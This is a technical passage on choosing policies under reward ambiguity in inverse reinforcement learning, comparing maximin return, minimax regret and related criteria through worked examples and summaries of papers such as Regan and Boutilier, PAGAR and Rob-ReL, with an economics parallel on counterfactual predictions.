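If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, a feasible reward stays feasible when any multiple of an averaged shaping term is added to it. Suppose this term gives some policies a higher return than others in the target environment. Then every policy has infinite worst-case regret, because finite worst-case regret would require a policy to have both the highest return under the term, for large positive multiples, and the lowest, for large negative ones.

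### Maximin return inside a box

A common way to keep worst-case regret finite is to bound the rewards. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli describe a version in which the reward for each action in each state must lie between −1 and 1. Every policy's return then lies between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which bounds the regret.

Restricting rewards to the box doesn't make maximin return useful if the demonstrator is optimal. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a reward of −1 at every step is feasible whatever the demonstrator does. Under this reward, every policy has return $-1/(1-\gamma)$, the lowest possible for any reward in the box. All policies therefore have the same worst-case return, and maximin return can't distinguish between them.

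For example, take the demonstrator who always goes left, with a discount factor of 0.5. If left, right, A and B all have a reward of −1, both actions at Start have a return of −2 in the original and target environments. So maximin return gives no reason to choose left over right, even where the demonstrator's behaviour shows that left is at least as good.

Assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action does not help, because it excludes the constant reward but not rewards arbitrarily close to it. For instance, the reward could be −0.999 for left and −1 for everything else.

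The tie breaks if runs can end in the target environment, but not in a useful way. Suppose someone adds a button at Start that ends the run. A policy that presses it immediately can lose at most 1, while any policy that keeps running can lose 2. Maximin return therefore selects pressing the button, regardless of what the demonstrator did.

A soft-optimal demonstrator with unequal action probabilities rules out the constant reward, but only just. Let all four rewards in the example lie between $-m$ and $m$, where $m$ is at least 0.7. The feasible rewards satisfy $x_{\text{left}}+x_A-x_{\text{right}}-x_B=\log 4$. The worst reward therefore has everything at $-m$ except the payment for left or the payment in A, one of which must be higher by 1.39. In the target environment, a policy that goes left with probability $p$ then has a lowest return of

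$$-2m+1.39\,\min(p,\,1-p).$$

The best choice is a coin toss. With $m=100$, it guarantees a return of −199.3, compared with −200 for always going left or always going right.

### Comparing returns under the same reward

These failures occur because maximin return compares one policy's return under one reward with another policy's return under a different reward. The result then depends mostly on how low the return could be for every policy. A relative criterion compares policies under the same reward, so anything that changes all their returns equally cancels.

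Regret does this by subtracting a policy's return from the best return possible under the same reward. If runs never end, every policy has zero regret under a constant reward, so the lowest constant reward no longer affects the choice. For this reason, Regan and Boutilier (2009) prefer minimax regret in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that a reward should count against a policy only if another policy would have done better under it. They credit the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but did not endorse it.

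Another relative criterion uses the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, copied into the target environment, as the point of comparison:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J^{\pi}(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r)\big].$$

Copying the demonstrator always scores zero under this criterion, so another policy scores higher only if it improves on the demonstrator under every feasible reward. If the demonstrator is optimal, no policy can score above zero, because the zero reward is feasible and makes all returns equal. Copying scores zero even when it is a bad choice. If $\Delta$ is 10 in the example, the copied policy goes left with probability 0.8 and earns 6.89 less than a policy that always goes right, a loss that regret measures.

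### The example with a limit on values

The regret in the example depends only on $\Delta$, so bounding $\Delta$ is enough to keep it finite. Suppose the analyst assumes $|v(A)-v(B)|\le K$. Maximin return would still fail, because $v(\text{Start})$ is unbounded and can lower every policy's return by any amount. We count only the reward, not the entropy bonus.

The advantage of left over right in the target environment now lies between $1.39-K$ and $1.39+K$. If $K$ is below 1.39, left is best under every remaining reward and the pessimist should always go left. If $K$ is larger, a policy that goes left with probability $p$ faces two possible losses. When B is as good as possible relative to A, it loses $(1-p)(K+1.39)$ by sometimes going right. When A is as good as possible relative to B, it loses $p(K-1.39)$ by sometimes going left. Raising $p$ reduces one loss and increases the other, so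 the largest loss is smallest where they are equal:

$$p=\frac12+\frac{\log 4}{2K},\qquad \text{worst-case regret}=\frac{K^2-(\log 4)^2}{2K}.$$

| Limit $K$ on the difference in value | Chance of going left under minimax regret | Worst-case regret | Worst-case regret of copying the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.847 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 4.90 | 6.89 |

Randomising helps because it hedges between the two cases. With $K=2$, always going left risks a loss of 0.61, and going right about 15 per cent of the time cuts this to 0.52. But the regret is an average over the policy's randomness. In any single run the agent ends up in A or B, and with $K=10$ it could still lose 8.61 or 11.39.

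The demonstrator goes left with probability 0.8 in every row of the table, so the analyst cannot learn which row applies by watching it at Start, however long they watch. The limit determines whether the answer is a firm recommendation or close to a coin toss, and the analyst has to base it on other information, such as what the demonstrator could plausibly gain or lose in A and B.

The shape of the limit matters as well as its size. Suppose the analyst instead limits each of the four rewards to between −1 and 1, so that the allowed rewards form a box. The demonstrator's behaviour requires $x_{\text{left}}-x_{\text{right}}$ and $x_A-x_B$ to add up to 1.39, and the box is symmetric in these two differences. For every reward in the box that explains the behaviour by a preference for left, another explains it by an equally strong preference for A. These two rewards have opposite optimal actions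 in the target environment, so the minimax-regret policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and its worst-case regret is 1.31. Widening the box raises this regret but doesn't change the probabilities.

The limit on $\Delta$ favours left because its midpoint is $\Delta=0$, where A and B have the same value and the demonstrator must like going left for its own sake. Neither limit is neutral. Lazzati and Metelli raise the same concern about the box from −1 to 1, saying it isn't clear what bias comes from using this bounded set rather than another.

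The rewards consistent with an optimal demonstrator form a cone, so doubling the box that bounds them doubles every reward in the feasible set. All regrets double too, so the minimax regret policy stays the same. To justify the choice of policy, the analyst therefore has to justify only the box's shape, though the policy's worst-case regret still scales with the box's size.

### Linear problems and convex problems

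To see which of these problems a computer can solve, it helps to describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then

$$r\cdot f=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)f(s,a).$$

In the target environment of the example, a policy that goes left with probability $p$ has frequencies of $p$ for left, $1-p$ for right, $1-p$ for A and $p$ for B. When the dynamics are known, the possible frequencies are the solutions of a set of linear equations and inequalities, so they form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Dividing each frequency by the total frequency for its state turns the frequencies back into a policy.

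The feasible sets for optimal and soft-optimal demonstrators are also defined by linear inequalities or equations, so intersecting either with a box gives a polytope of rewards. The return is linear in the reward when the policy is fixed, and linear in the frequencies when the reward is fixed. Linear programming can therefore find both the worst reward for a given policy and the best policy for a given reward. Regan and Boutilier compute maximin return by solving a pair of linear programs. Comparing a policy's return with the demonstrator's is just as easy, because the demonstrator's frequencies are fixed.

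Minimax regret is also easy if the analyst has a short list of candidate rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$. An ordinary planning algorithm computes the best return $J^*(r_i)$ for each one, and a linear program then finds the frequencies with the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$J^*(r_i)-r_i\cdot f\ \le\ \delta\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The problem is hard because it requires searching a whole polytope of rewards for the worst one. For a fixed policy, the regret is the maximum of many linear functions of the reward, one for each alternative policy, minus another linear function, so it is convex in the reward. Minimising a convex function is usually manageable because following the slope downhill leads to the lowest point. Maximising one is harder because following the slope uphill can end at a corner of the polytope that is higher than its neighbours but lower than some distant corner. A box of rewards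 for 900 state-action pairs has about $10^{271}$ corners, which is too many to check.

| Criterion | Finding the worst reward for a given policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | Linear | All policies tie for an optimal demonstrator if runs never end |
| Return compared with the demonstrator's | Linear | Never counts copying as a loss |
| Minimax regret | Maximises a convex function, generally hard | Expensive to compute exactly |

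Two recent papers prove hardness results for a related problem with uncertain dynamics. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) shows that minimax regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of environments and a single policy. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into an environment. A policy sets each variable to true or false and has zero regret in an environment exactly when these settings satisfy its clause. Finding a policy with zero regret everywhere would therefore solve 3-SAT, a problem with no known fast general method. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves NP-hardness for environments in which the uncertainty about each action is separate from the rest.

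These proofs matter when the pessimist is also unsure of the target dynamics. The same policy then has different visitation frequencies in each possible environment, so the problem is no longer linear in a single set of frequencies. The proofs don't apply when the dynamics are known and the list of rewards is finite, since the linear program above solves that case.

### Adding the worst rewards one at a time

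Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the polytope's huge number of corners by adding rewards to a list only as needed. A linear program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the rewards on the list, and a search then finds the reward in the whole polytope under which this policy has the most regret. If that regret is higher than the worst-case regret the linear program computed, the method adds the new reward to the list and repeats both steps. Otherwise, the policy is the minimax regret policy.

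In the example with $K=2$, we could begin with an empty list and the policy that always goes left.

1. The search finds $\Delta=2$, under which always going left has a regret of 0.61. This reward goes on the list.
2. The best policy for the list is now to always go right. The search finds $\Delta=-2$, with a regret of 3.39, and adds it.
3. The best policy for both rewards goes left with probability 0.847 and has a regret of 0.52 under each. The search finds nothing worse, so the method stops.

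Two rewards were enough, although infinitely many are feasible. Regan and Boutilier also found that their method needed relatively few rewards on randomly generated problems. The slow part is the search, which they write as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every action in every state, the program has a variable that is 1 if the best alternative policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. Solving time grows so quickly with problem size that they consider the exact method practical only for small problems.

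They therefore also tried a faster version that lets these variables take values between 0 and 1. Its average error was well under 10 per cent and did not grow with the number of states. The reward it finds is still feasible, so the regret under that reward is possible, but another feasible reward may give higher regret. The method can therefore underestimate the worst-case regret, which is a problem when the aim is to guard against the worst case.

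Stopping the exact method early is safer. The linear program considers only some of the rewards, so its answer is never above the minimax regret. The exact search gives the worst-case regret of the current policy, which is never below the minimax regret. The gap between these two values limits how much the policy can still improve, so an analyst can stop when the gap is small. On random problems with ten states and five actions, most of the gap closed early.

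*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) adopts the same set-up, with a bounded polytope of rewards and minimax regret as the criterion.

### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier wanted to help people who find it hard to write down a reward. Their polytope can include limits an expert gives in advance or constraints from observed behaviour. They shrink it by asking the user yes-or-no questions such as "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the current limits on $r(s,a)$, so either answer halves the interval.

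They compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. One rule picks the reward with the widest interval. The other multiplies the interval's width by how often the reward's state and action occur under the minimax regret policy, or under the best alternative for that policy's worst-case reward. A reward that neither policy collects doesn't affect the current regret, so the second rule doesn't select it.

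On 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the second rule reduced minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. At the end, the total width of the intervals was still 67.8 per cent of its initial value. The first rule cut the total width to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

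The team also tested a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 combinations, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. Minimax regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 per cent of the combinations. When the team used maximin return to choose policies and questions, the questions covered about 68 per cent of the combinations and the policies were worse. In the experiments with random problems, the regret-based policies eventually had a higher worst-case return than the maximin policies, because better questions had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

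The Start example shows why so few answers can be enough. Learning whether A is worth at least 1.39 more than B would determine the best action in the target environment and bring the regret to zero, while learning $v(\text{Start})$ exactly would not help. But these experiments rely on a user who knows the true reward and answers correctly, and an engineer who has only a trained policy network has no such user to ask.

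### Maximin over consistent rewards

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, apply maximin return to environments that contain things the demonstrator never encountered. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, with weights between −1 and 1. A reward counts as consistent if, under that reward, the demonstrator's policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy. The old and new environments may have different dynamics as long as they share features.

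They illustrate the criterion with two routes and two possible rewards.

| Route | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top (the demonstrator's choice) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 |

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=25$, both rewards are consistent, since the demonstrator loses nothing under reward 1 and 20 under reward 2. Maximin return selects the bottom route, which guarantees 90. Apprenticeship learning, which aims to do at least as well as the demonstrator under every candidate reward, must select the top route because the bottom one earns 10 less than the demonstrator under reward 1.

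The decisions in this example depend heavily on the tolerance. Huang and colleagues also allow mixtures of the two rewards. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the consistent mixtures are those under which the top route earns at least 90, so the two routes tie on guaranteed return. With any larger tolerance, up to 20, the top route guarantees only $90-\varepsilon$, and the maximin-return policy never takes it, even though the demonstrator did. The minimax-regret policy changes gradually, taking the top route with probability $10/(10+\varepsilon)$, which is 1 for a tolerance of zero, two thirds for 5 and one third for 20.

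To compute the maximin policy, Huang and colleagues describe each policy by its feature totals $\mu$, the expected discounted sum of each feature. With weights $w$, the return is $w\cdot\mu$, and the problem becomes a linear program:

$$\text{maximise } z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\le w\cdot\mu\ \text{ for every consistent } w,\ \text{ with }\mu\text{ achievable by some policy}.$$

The program has infinitely many constraints, so they cannot all be listed. The ellipsoid method needs only a procedure that checks a proposed solution and, if it violates any constraints, returns one of them. The method keeps an ellipsoid that is known to contain a solution and checks its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method uses that constraint to cut away part of the ellipsoid, then encloses the rest in a smaller one.

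An ordinary planning algorithm can check whether weights $w$ are consistent by computing the best policy under $w$. If that policy beats the demonstrator by more than $\varepsilon$, the weights are inconsistent, and comparing the two policies gives the violated constraint. Huang and colleagues prove that the whole procedure takes polynomial time if the planning algorithm is exact and itself takes polynomial time. Maximin return is therefore tractable even when there are far too many inequalities to store.

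The procedure is slow in practice, because it runs the ellipsoid method inside another ellipsoid method. Their second algorithm treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the agent takes the best policy for the sum of all earlier weights, and an imaginary opponent takes the consistent weights that are worst for the agent's earlier policies. Both add random noise to these sums, which gives the method its name, follow-the-perturbed-leader. The final policy picks one of the agent's policies at random. After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-2\xi$, its guaranteed return is within

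$$\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best possible. With five features and a confidence of 90 per cent, this formula promises an error below 1 only after about 104,000 rounds, though the algorithm may do better than the bound.

In a test, the demonstrator crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to reach a goal in a 50 by 50 grid that also had a fifth type. The maximin policy avoided the new terrain entirely and otherwise preferred the same terrain as the demonstrator. A comparison policy, which gave the new terrain a random weight, sometimes crossed it. When the agent's moves had random outcomes, the maximin policy stayed farther from the new terrain.

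Another test used CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Huang and colleagues added a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right, without telling the agent what either one did. One demonstrator had learned with only the blue block present and moved right, away from it. When the agent had only this demonstrator to learn from, it stayed in a narrow range between the blocks. A second demonstrator had learned with only the yellow block present and also moved right, towards it. When the agent had both demonstrators, it went further right because the yellow block no longer looked dangerous.

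The agent avoids the fifth terrain in these tests largely because of the limit on the weights. The demonstrations give no information about that terrain, so its worst possible weight is the lower limit, −1, and the agent would have avoided it even if it had been the best terrain on the grid. If the lower limit on that weight had been −0.01, crossing the terrain might have been the cautious choice.

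The tie described earlier can also arise in this framework. If every state has exactly one type of terrain and runs never end, setting all the weights to −1 gives a constant reward that is consistent with any demonstrator. A goal that ends the run can break the tie, because longer routes then have a lower total reward.

### Training against an adversary

Linear programs and ellipsoids are of little use when the policy and the reward are both neural networks. For this case, *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) uses adversarial training to seek minimax regret. It trains two policies and a reward network together. The protagonist is the policy the engineer will use. The antagonist is trained to get the highest return under the current reward, and the reward network is trained to widen the gap between the two policies' returns. This gap serves as a proxy for the protagonist's regret, and the protagonist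 is trained to reduce it.

The reward network must represent a reward that fits the demonstrations. Zhou and Li score a reward by the demonstrator's return minus the highest sum of return and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve, and accept the reward if the score is at least $\delta$. Without the entropy bonus, this condition is Lazzati and colleagues' threshold on the demonstrator's regret.

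Their worked example shows why they don't use only the best-fitting reward. The task is to visit each of two states with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. A policy succeeds only if it takes the second of two actions at the start with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. Each candidate reward mixes a reward for visiting one state with a reward for visiting the other. The best-fitting mixture rewards visiting only one state, and its optimal policy always takes the second action and fails. With a threshold below 1.1, the set contains enough other mixtures for the minimax regret policy to succeed.

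Zhou and Li also give conditions under which minimax regret avoids the policies that are certain to fail. Suppose that under every reward aligned with the task, policies that earn between 90 and 100 succeed, policies that earn between 0 and 30 fail, and those in between may do either. Suppose also that some policy earns at least 90 under all the aligned rewards and has a regret below 60 under all the misaligned ones. This policy's worst-case regret is below 60, so the minimax regret policy's is too. The minimax regret policy therefore earns more than 40 under every aligned reward, so it isn't certain to fail, though it could still earn 50 and fail. An engineer who doesn't know the task also can't check whether the conditions hold.

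The successor paper, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024), defines a task by a set of acceptable policies, and an aligned reward as one that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 policies are acceptable, and the candidate set contains at least one aligned reward. A policy that ranks in the top 49 under every candidate must then be acceptable, because the top 50 under the aligned reward are exactly the acceptable policies.

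This argument limits how large the set can be. Zhou and Li admit a reward if at most $k$ policies do as well as the demonstrator under it. If $k$ is below 50, the demonstrator's own policy meets the requirement, so a solution exists. If $k$ could be any number, the set would contain all rewards, and no policy could do well under all of them. Since the number of acceptable policies is unknown, they suggest starting with a small $k$ and adjusting it based on training results. In practice they replace $k$ with the threshold $\delta$, because there may be infinitely many policies.

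However, a threshold on fit doesn't limit the size of the rewards. Adding enormous shaping terms to a reward doesn't change how well it fits, and as in the Start example, these terms can cause unlimited regret once the dynamics change. The worked example avoids this problem by allowing only mixtures of two fixed rewards. With a neural network, the limit on reward size comes from the network's design and training, so it is harder to state and defend than a box.

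Zhou and Li prove that the minimax regret problem is convex in the protagonist policy, but finding the worst reward is still hard, and gradient training isn't guaranteed to find it. If the reward network misses the worst reward, or the antagonist falls short of the best return, the measured regret is too low. Zhou and Li report that their method outperforms standard imitation learning methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changes. These results are evidence that training against many rewards produces better policies on the tasks they tried, but they don't bound the regret under a reward that training never found.

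## Judging whether the worst-case answer is informative

The minimax regret criterion yields a policy even when the demonstrator's behaviour has no bearing on the choice. To check whether the demonstration informed the recommendation, an analyst can compare the worst-case regret with and without it. With the demonstration, this regret is zero in the environment where the demonstrator acted, but in a changed environment it can be as high as without any demonstration.

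### No regret in the original environment

Suppose the chosen policy will run in the original environment. If the demonstrator is optimal, its policy $\pi_E$ is optimal under every reward in the feasible set $\mathcal R$, by the set's definition. Copying the demonstrator therefore has a worst-case regret of zero:

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\pi}J^{\pi}(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r)\Big]=0.$$

Copying an optimal demonstrator has zero regret, and regret can't be negative, so no other policy has a better worst case. This holds however large the rewards are. If the analyst knows only that the demonstrator loses at most $t$ compared with the best policy, copying the demonstrator has a worst-case regret of at most $t$.

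If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the feasible rewards differ only by shaping, which changes every policy's return in the original environment by the same constant. This constant cancels in the regret, so each policy has the same regret under all feasible rewards, and a policy that is optimal for one of them has zero regret under all of them. If the temperature is unknown, a policy's regret can also differ by a positive factor between feasible rewards, but an optimal policy's regret is still zero under all of them.

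Copying a soft-optimal demonstrator has no regret if entropy bonuses count as well as the reward. If only the reward counts, copying is slightly suboptimal, with a regret of 0.28 in the example with Start, A and B. Ordinary planning with any feasible reward removes this loss, so a worst-case search gives no further improvement.

With an optimal demonstrator, planning with an arbitrary feasible reward can fail even in the original environment, because the zero reward is feasible. Lazzati and Metelli show that in tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy may earn nothing where the demonstrator earns $H$. Minimax regret and copying the demonstrator both avoid this loss.

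### A demonstration that is worth nothing

In the target environment of the example, left leads to B and right leads to A. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and always goes left, the discount factor is 0.5, and all four rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let

$$y=x_{\text{left}}-x_{\text{right}},\qquad z=x_A-x_B.$$

Both differences lie between −2 and 2. In the original environment, left beats right by $y+z$, so the demonstration shows that $y+z\ge 0$. In the target environment, left beats right by $y-z$.

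Without the demonstration, $y-z$ could be anything from −4 to 4. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ loses $4(1-p)$ at one extreme and $4p$ at the other. The larger loss is smallest at $p=1/2$, where both are 2, so the minimax regret is 2.

With the demonstration, the extremes are still possible:

- If left and B pay 1 while right and A pay −1, then $y=2$ and $z=-2$, so left is better by 4 in the target environment.
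- If right and A pay 1 while left and B pay −1, then $y=-2$ and $z=2$, so right is better by 4.

In both cases $y+z=0$, so going left was optimal in the original environment. The range of $y-z$ hasn't changed, the best policy is still a coin toss, and the minimax regret is still 2. Assuming the demonstrator takes every optimal action doesn't help, because rewards arbitrarily close to these two remain feasible.

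The demonstration becomes useful if the environment changes less. Suppose each action leads to its old destination with probability $1-e$ and to the other state with probability $e$. Left then beats right by $y+(1-2e)z$. For $e$ up to 1/2, the minimax regret is $2(1-e)$ without the demonstration and $4e(1-e)$ with it.

| Chance $e$ of reaching the other state | Minimax regret without the demonstration | Minimax regret with it | Chance of going left with it |
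|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The demonstration removes a fraction $1-2e$ of the regret, or none if the actions lead to the other state at least half the time.

### Feedback, application and loss

The value of a demonstration therefore depends on what it is used for, and Lazzati and Metelli build their framework around this. They use "feedback" to mean any known fact that limits the possible rewards, such as that a demonstrator is optimal, that a demonstrator loses at most $t$, or that a person prefers one trajectory to another. Each piece of feedback has its own feasible set, and several pieces together leave only the rewards in all of their sets.

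An application consists of the objects the analyst can choose from and a loss for each choice under each reward.

| Application | What the analyst chooses | Loss if the true reward is $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a new environment | A policy | The policy's regret there |
| Imitation | A policy | The gap between its return and the demonstrator's |
| Comparing two policies | A number | The distance from the true difference in return |
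| Recovering the reward | A reward | The distance from $r$ |

The uninformativeness of the feedback for an application, written $\mathcal I$, is the worst-case loss that remains after the robust choice. For the optimal demonstrator who always goes left, $\mathcal I$ is 0 for planning in the original environment and 2 for planning in the target environment. Extra feedback can only shrink the feasible set, so it never raises $\mathcal I$. The value without any feedback is therefore an upper bound, and the analyst can judge other values against it.

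Skalse and colleagues had asked whether all feasible rewards give the same answer, which is a yes-or-no question. Lazzati and Metelli show what a number adds with a single choice among three actions. Under one feasible reward, the first action pays 1 and the others pay nothing. Under the only other feasible reward, the first action pays 0.99, the second pays 1 and the third pays nothing. The best action differs, so the ambiguity counts as harmful in the yes-or-no test, yet someone who takes the first action never loses more than 0.01. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an even mixture of the first two actions would be better still. This is a slip, since the mixture would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action about 99 per cent of the time.)

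Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning pick one feasible reward and treat it as the true one. How much a robust choice improves on this depends on the loss. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, as a distance does, the robust choice can at best halve the largest possible loss. Regret doesn't behave like a distance, and the robust choice can sometimes eliminate it entirely. In the original environment, choosing an arbitrary feasible reward can lead to a regret of $H$, while the robust choice has zero regret.

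When the analyst must provide a reward, the robust choice can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose one feasible reward assigns 1, 0 and 0.5 to three actions, another assigns 0, 1 and 0.5, and all mixtures of the two are also feasible. A reward that makes the third action uniquely best leads to a loss of at most 0.5. No feasible reward does this, because a feasible reward always assigns at least as much to one of the other two actions.

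Judging the worst-case answer to be uninformative depends on assuming that the behaviour model is correct. Assuming a perfectly optimal demonstrator leaves fewer possible rewards than allowing for small mistakes, so the calculated worst-case loss is never higher. But if the demonstrator does make mistakes, the true loss can exceed the calculated one.

### Comparing two policies with Rob-ReL

For planning, uninformativeness is hard to compute, because finding the worst reward for a policy means maximising a convex function. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, answers an easier question: how much better is policy $\pi^1$ than policy $\pi^2$ in the target environment? With both policies fixed, the difference in their returns is linear in the reward. Let $m$ and $M$ be its lowest and highest values over the feasible set. The best single estimate is the midpoint, and the largest possible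 error is half the width:

$$x=\frac{M+m}{2},\qquad \mathcal I=\frac{M-m}{2}.$$

The Rob-ReL algorithm accepts three types of feedback: demonstrations by nearly optimal demonstrators, comparisons between trajectories, and comparisons between policies. Someone might compare policies by watching two people drive and naming the better driver.

1. It uses recordings to estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state at each step.
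2. It explores the environments where the demonstrators acted. To check whether a demonstrator is nearly optimal for a candidate reward, it has to find the best policy for that reward there.
3. It searches for $m$ and $M$ by adjusting a candidate reward in small steps. Penalties push the candidate back towards the feasible set, and they grow for as long as the candidate violates a constraint.

The feasible set is convex for these types of feedback, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the estimate exceeds $\mathcal I$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The number of recordings and exploration runs needed grows polynomially, with a leading factor of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps.

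The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least $\xi$. Requiring a demonstrator to be exactly optimal rules out this margin, because no reward makes the demonstrator better than the best policy. The analyst therefore has to allow each demonstrator a regret of at least $\xi$. Halving $\xi$ makes the bound on the number of samples at least four times as large.

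Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a three-lane road. Each stretch of a lane holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, and at each of five steps a driver can steer left, stay in lane or steer right. Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm isn't given these values and has to estimate how much more Alice would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

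The algorithm received six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's values, along with the exact policies and dynamics. It computed that the difference lay between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of about 1.64, if that reward was at one end of the range and the truth was at the other.

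The range includes zero, so we can't tell from the feedback which policy Alice prefers. Always steering right could lose up to 0.62, and always steering left could lose up to 1.02.

### Predictions that survive unknown payoffs

Economists meet the same problem when they predict how people or firms would respond to a new tax or subsidy. Their behaviour models leave one free payoff per state, but some of these predictions, called counterfactuals, are the same whatever those payoffs are, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which ones.

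Observed choices determine exactly how much more an agent would earn by always taking one action than by always taking another. Potential shaping adds the same amount to both totals, so the difference does not change. A prediction is safe if it depends on the payoffs only through such differences.

| Change | Do past choices determine the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding amounts fixed in advance to the payoffs | Yes |
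| Multiplying all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
| Removing an action and leaving the other actions' dynamics alone | Yes |
| Changing one action's payoffs by a percentage | No |
| Changing the dynamics | Only under a strict condition |

The condition for new dynamics is that, for every action $a$ and a reference action $J$,

$$(I-\gamma T_a)(I-\gamma T_J)^{-1}=(I-\gamma T'_a)(I-\gamma T'_J)^{-1},$$

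where $T$ holds the old transition probabilities and $T'$ the new ones. Swapping the destinations of left and right violates it. The condition does hold if the change shifts probability between next states in the same way for every state and action, since every action then gains or loses the same amount.

The simulated market described earlier shows how much the exact form of a change matters. Entering the market costs the firm 9, so a subsidy of 0.9 and a subsidy of 10 per cent are equal. When demand is low, a firm outside the market enters with a probability of 73.0 per cent, and either subsidy raises this to 80.3 per cent. One model wrongly sets the scrap value to zero and another wrongly sets the fixed costs to zero, but both correctly predict 80.3 per cent for the subsidy of 0.9. For the subsidy of 10 per cent, the first predicts 72.5 per cent and the second 99.8 per cent. The estimated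 entry cost is −0.5 in the first model and 113.5 in the second, so a 10 per cent subsidy is about −0.05 in the first and 11.4 in the second.

Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make more predictions safe. Suppose a firm's payoff consists of a profit that depends on demand and a second part that depends only on its action and whether it is already in the market. If this form is correct and demand varies enough, past choices also determine how the firm would respond to a change in how demand evolves.

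The data may determine how an agent would behave after a change without determining how much its welfare would improve. Determining the welfare gain requires a further condition, which holds, for example, if the change does not affect the payoffs and dynamics of one action.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also test two predictions on real data about American farmland. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. One estimate of the owners' payoffs follows earlier work and sets the fixed part of the payoff from not planting to zero. The other does not need this assumption, because it uses land resale prices to measure how much owners expect to earn in future.

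| Prediction | Assuming zero | Using land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run response of cropland to crop returns (elasticity) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Change in cropland after a tax resembling one on fertiliser | +32% | −16% |

The elasticity depends only on the part of the payoffs that the data determine, so the two estimates had to agree. Their agreement isn't independent evidence that 0.57 is right, because both rest on the same model of how owners decide.

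The tax prediction depends on the free payoffs. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, and the simulated tax raises the cost of replanting without a break by a tenth of that benefit. If the free payoffs are assumed to be zero, the estimated cost of planting is $722 per acre after a year of crops and $2,584 after a fallow year. Leaving land fallow then appears to have a negative benefit, which turns the tax into a subsidy. Estimates that use land prices instead give costs of $1,229 and $1,119, so the benefit has the expected sign, but they assume that the price of a field equals its value to the owner.

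### Intervals for the remaining predictions

If the data don't determine a prediction, an economist can still report its range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) compute the lowest and highest values of an outcome over all payoffs that fit the observed choices and satisfy stated restrictions. They then add restrictions one at a time and show how the interval narrows.

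Their constructed example is a firm that enters and leaves a market with high or low demand, where a subsidy cuts entry costs by 20 per cent. They impose three sets of restrictions:

- **Basic limits:** staying out of the market pays nothing, fixed costs and entry costs aren't negative, and the economist knows the variable profits.
- **Profit limits:** an active firm earns at least as much when demand is high. Entering costs at least one period's profit, but no more than a firm could expect to earn by staying for ever.
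- **Constant scrap value:** a firm that leaves receives the same amount whether demand is high or low.

| Long-run effect of the subsidy | True value | Basic limits | Plus profit limits | Plus constant scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being active | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
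| Value of the firm | 0.951 | 0 to 1.823 | 0.449 to 1.823 | 0.639 to 1.823 |

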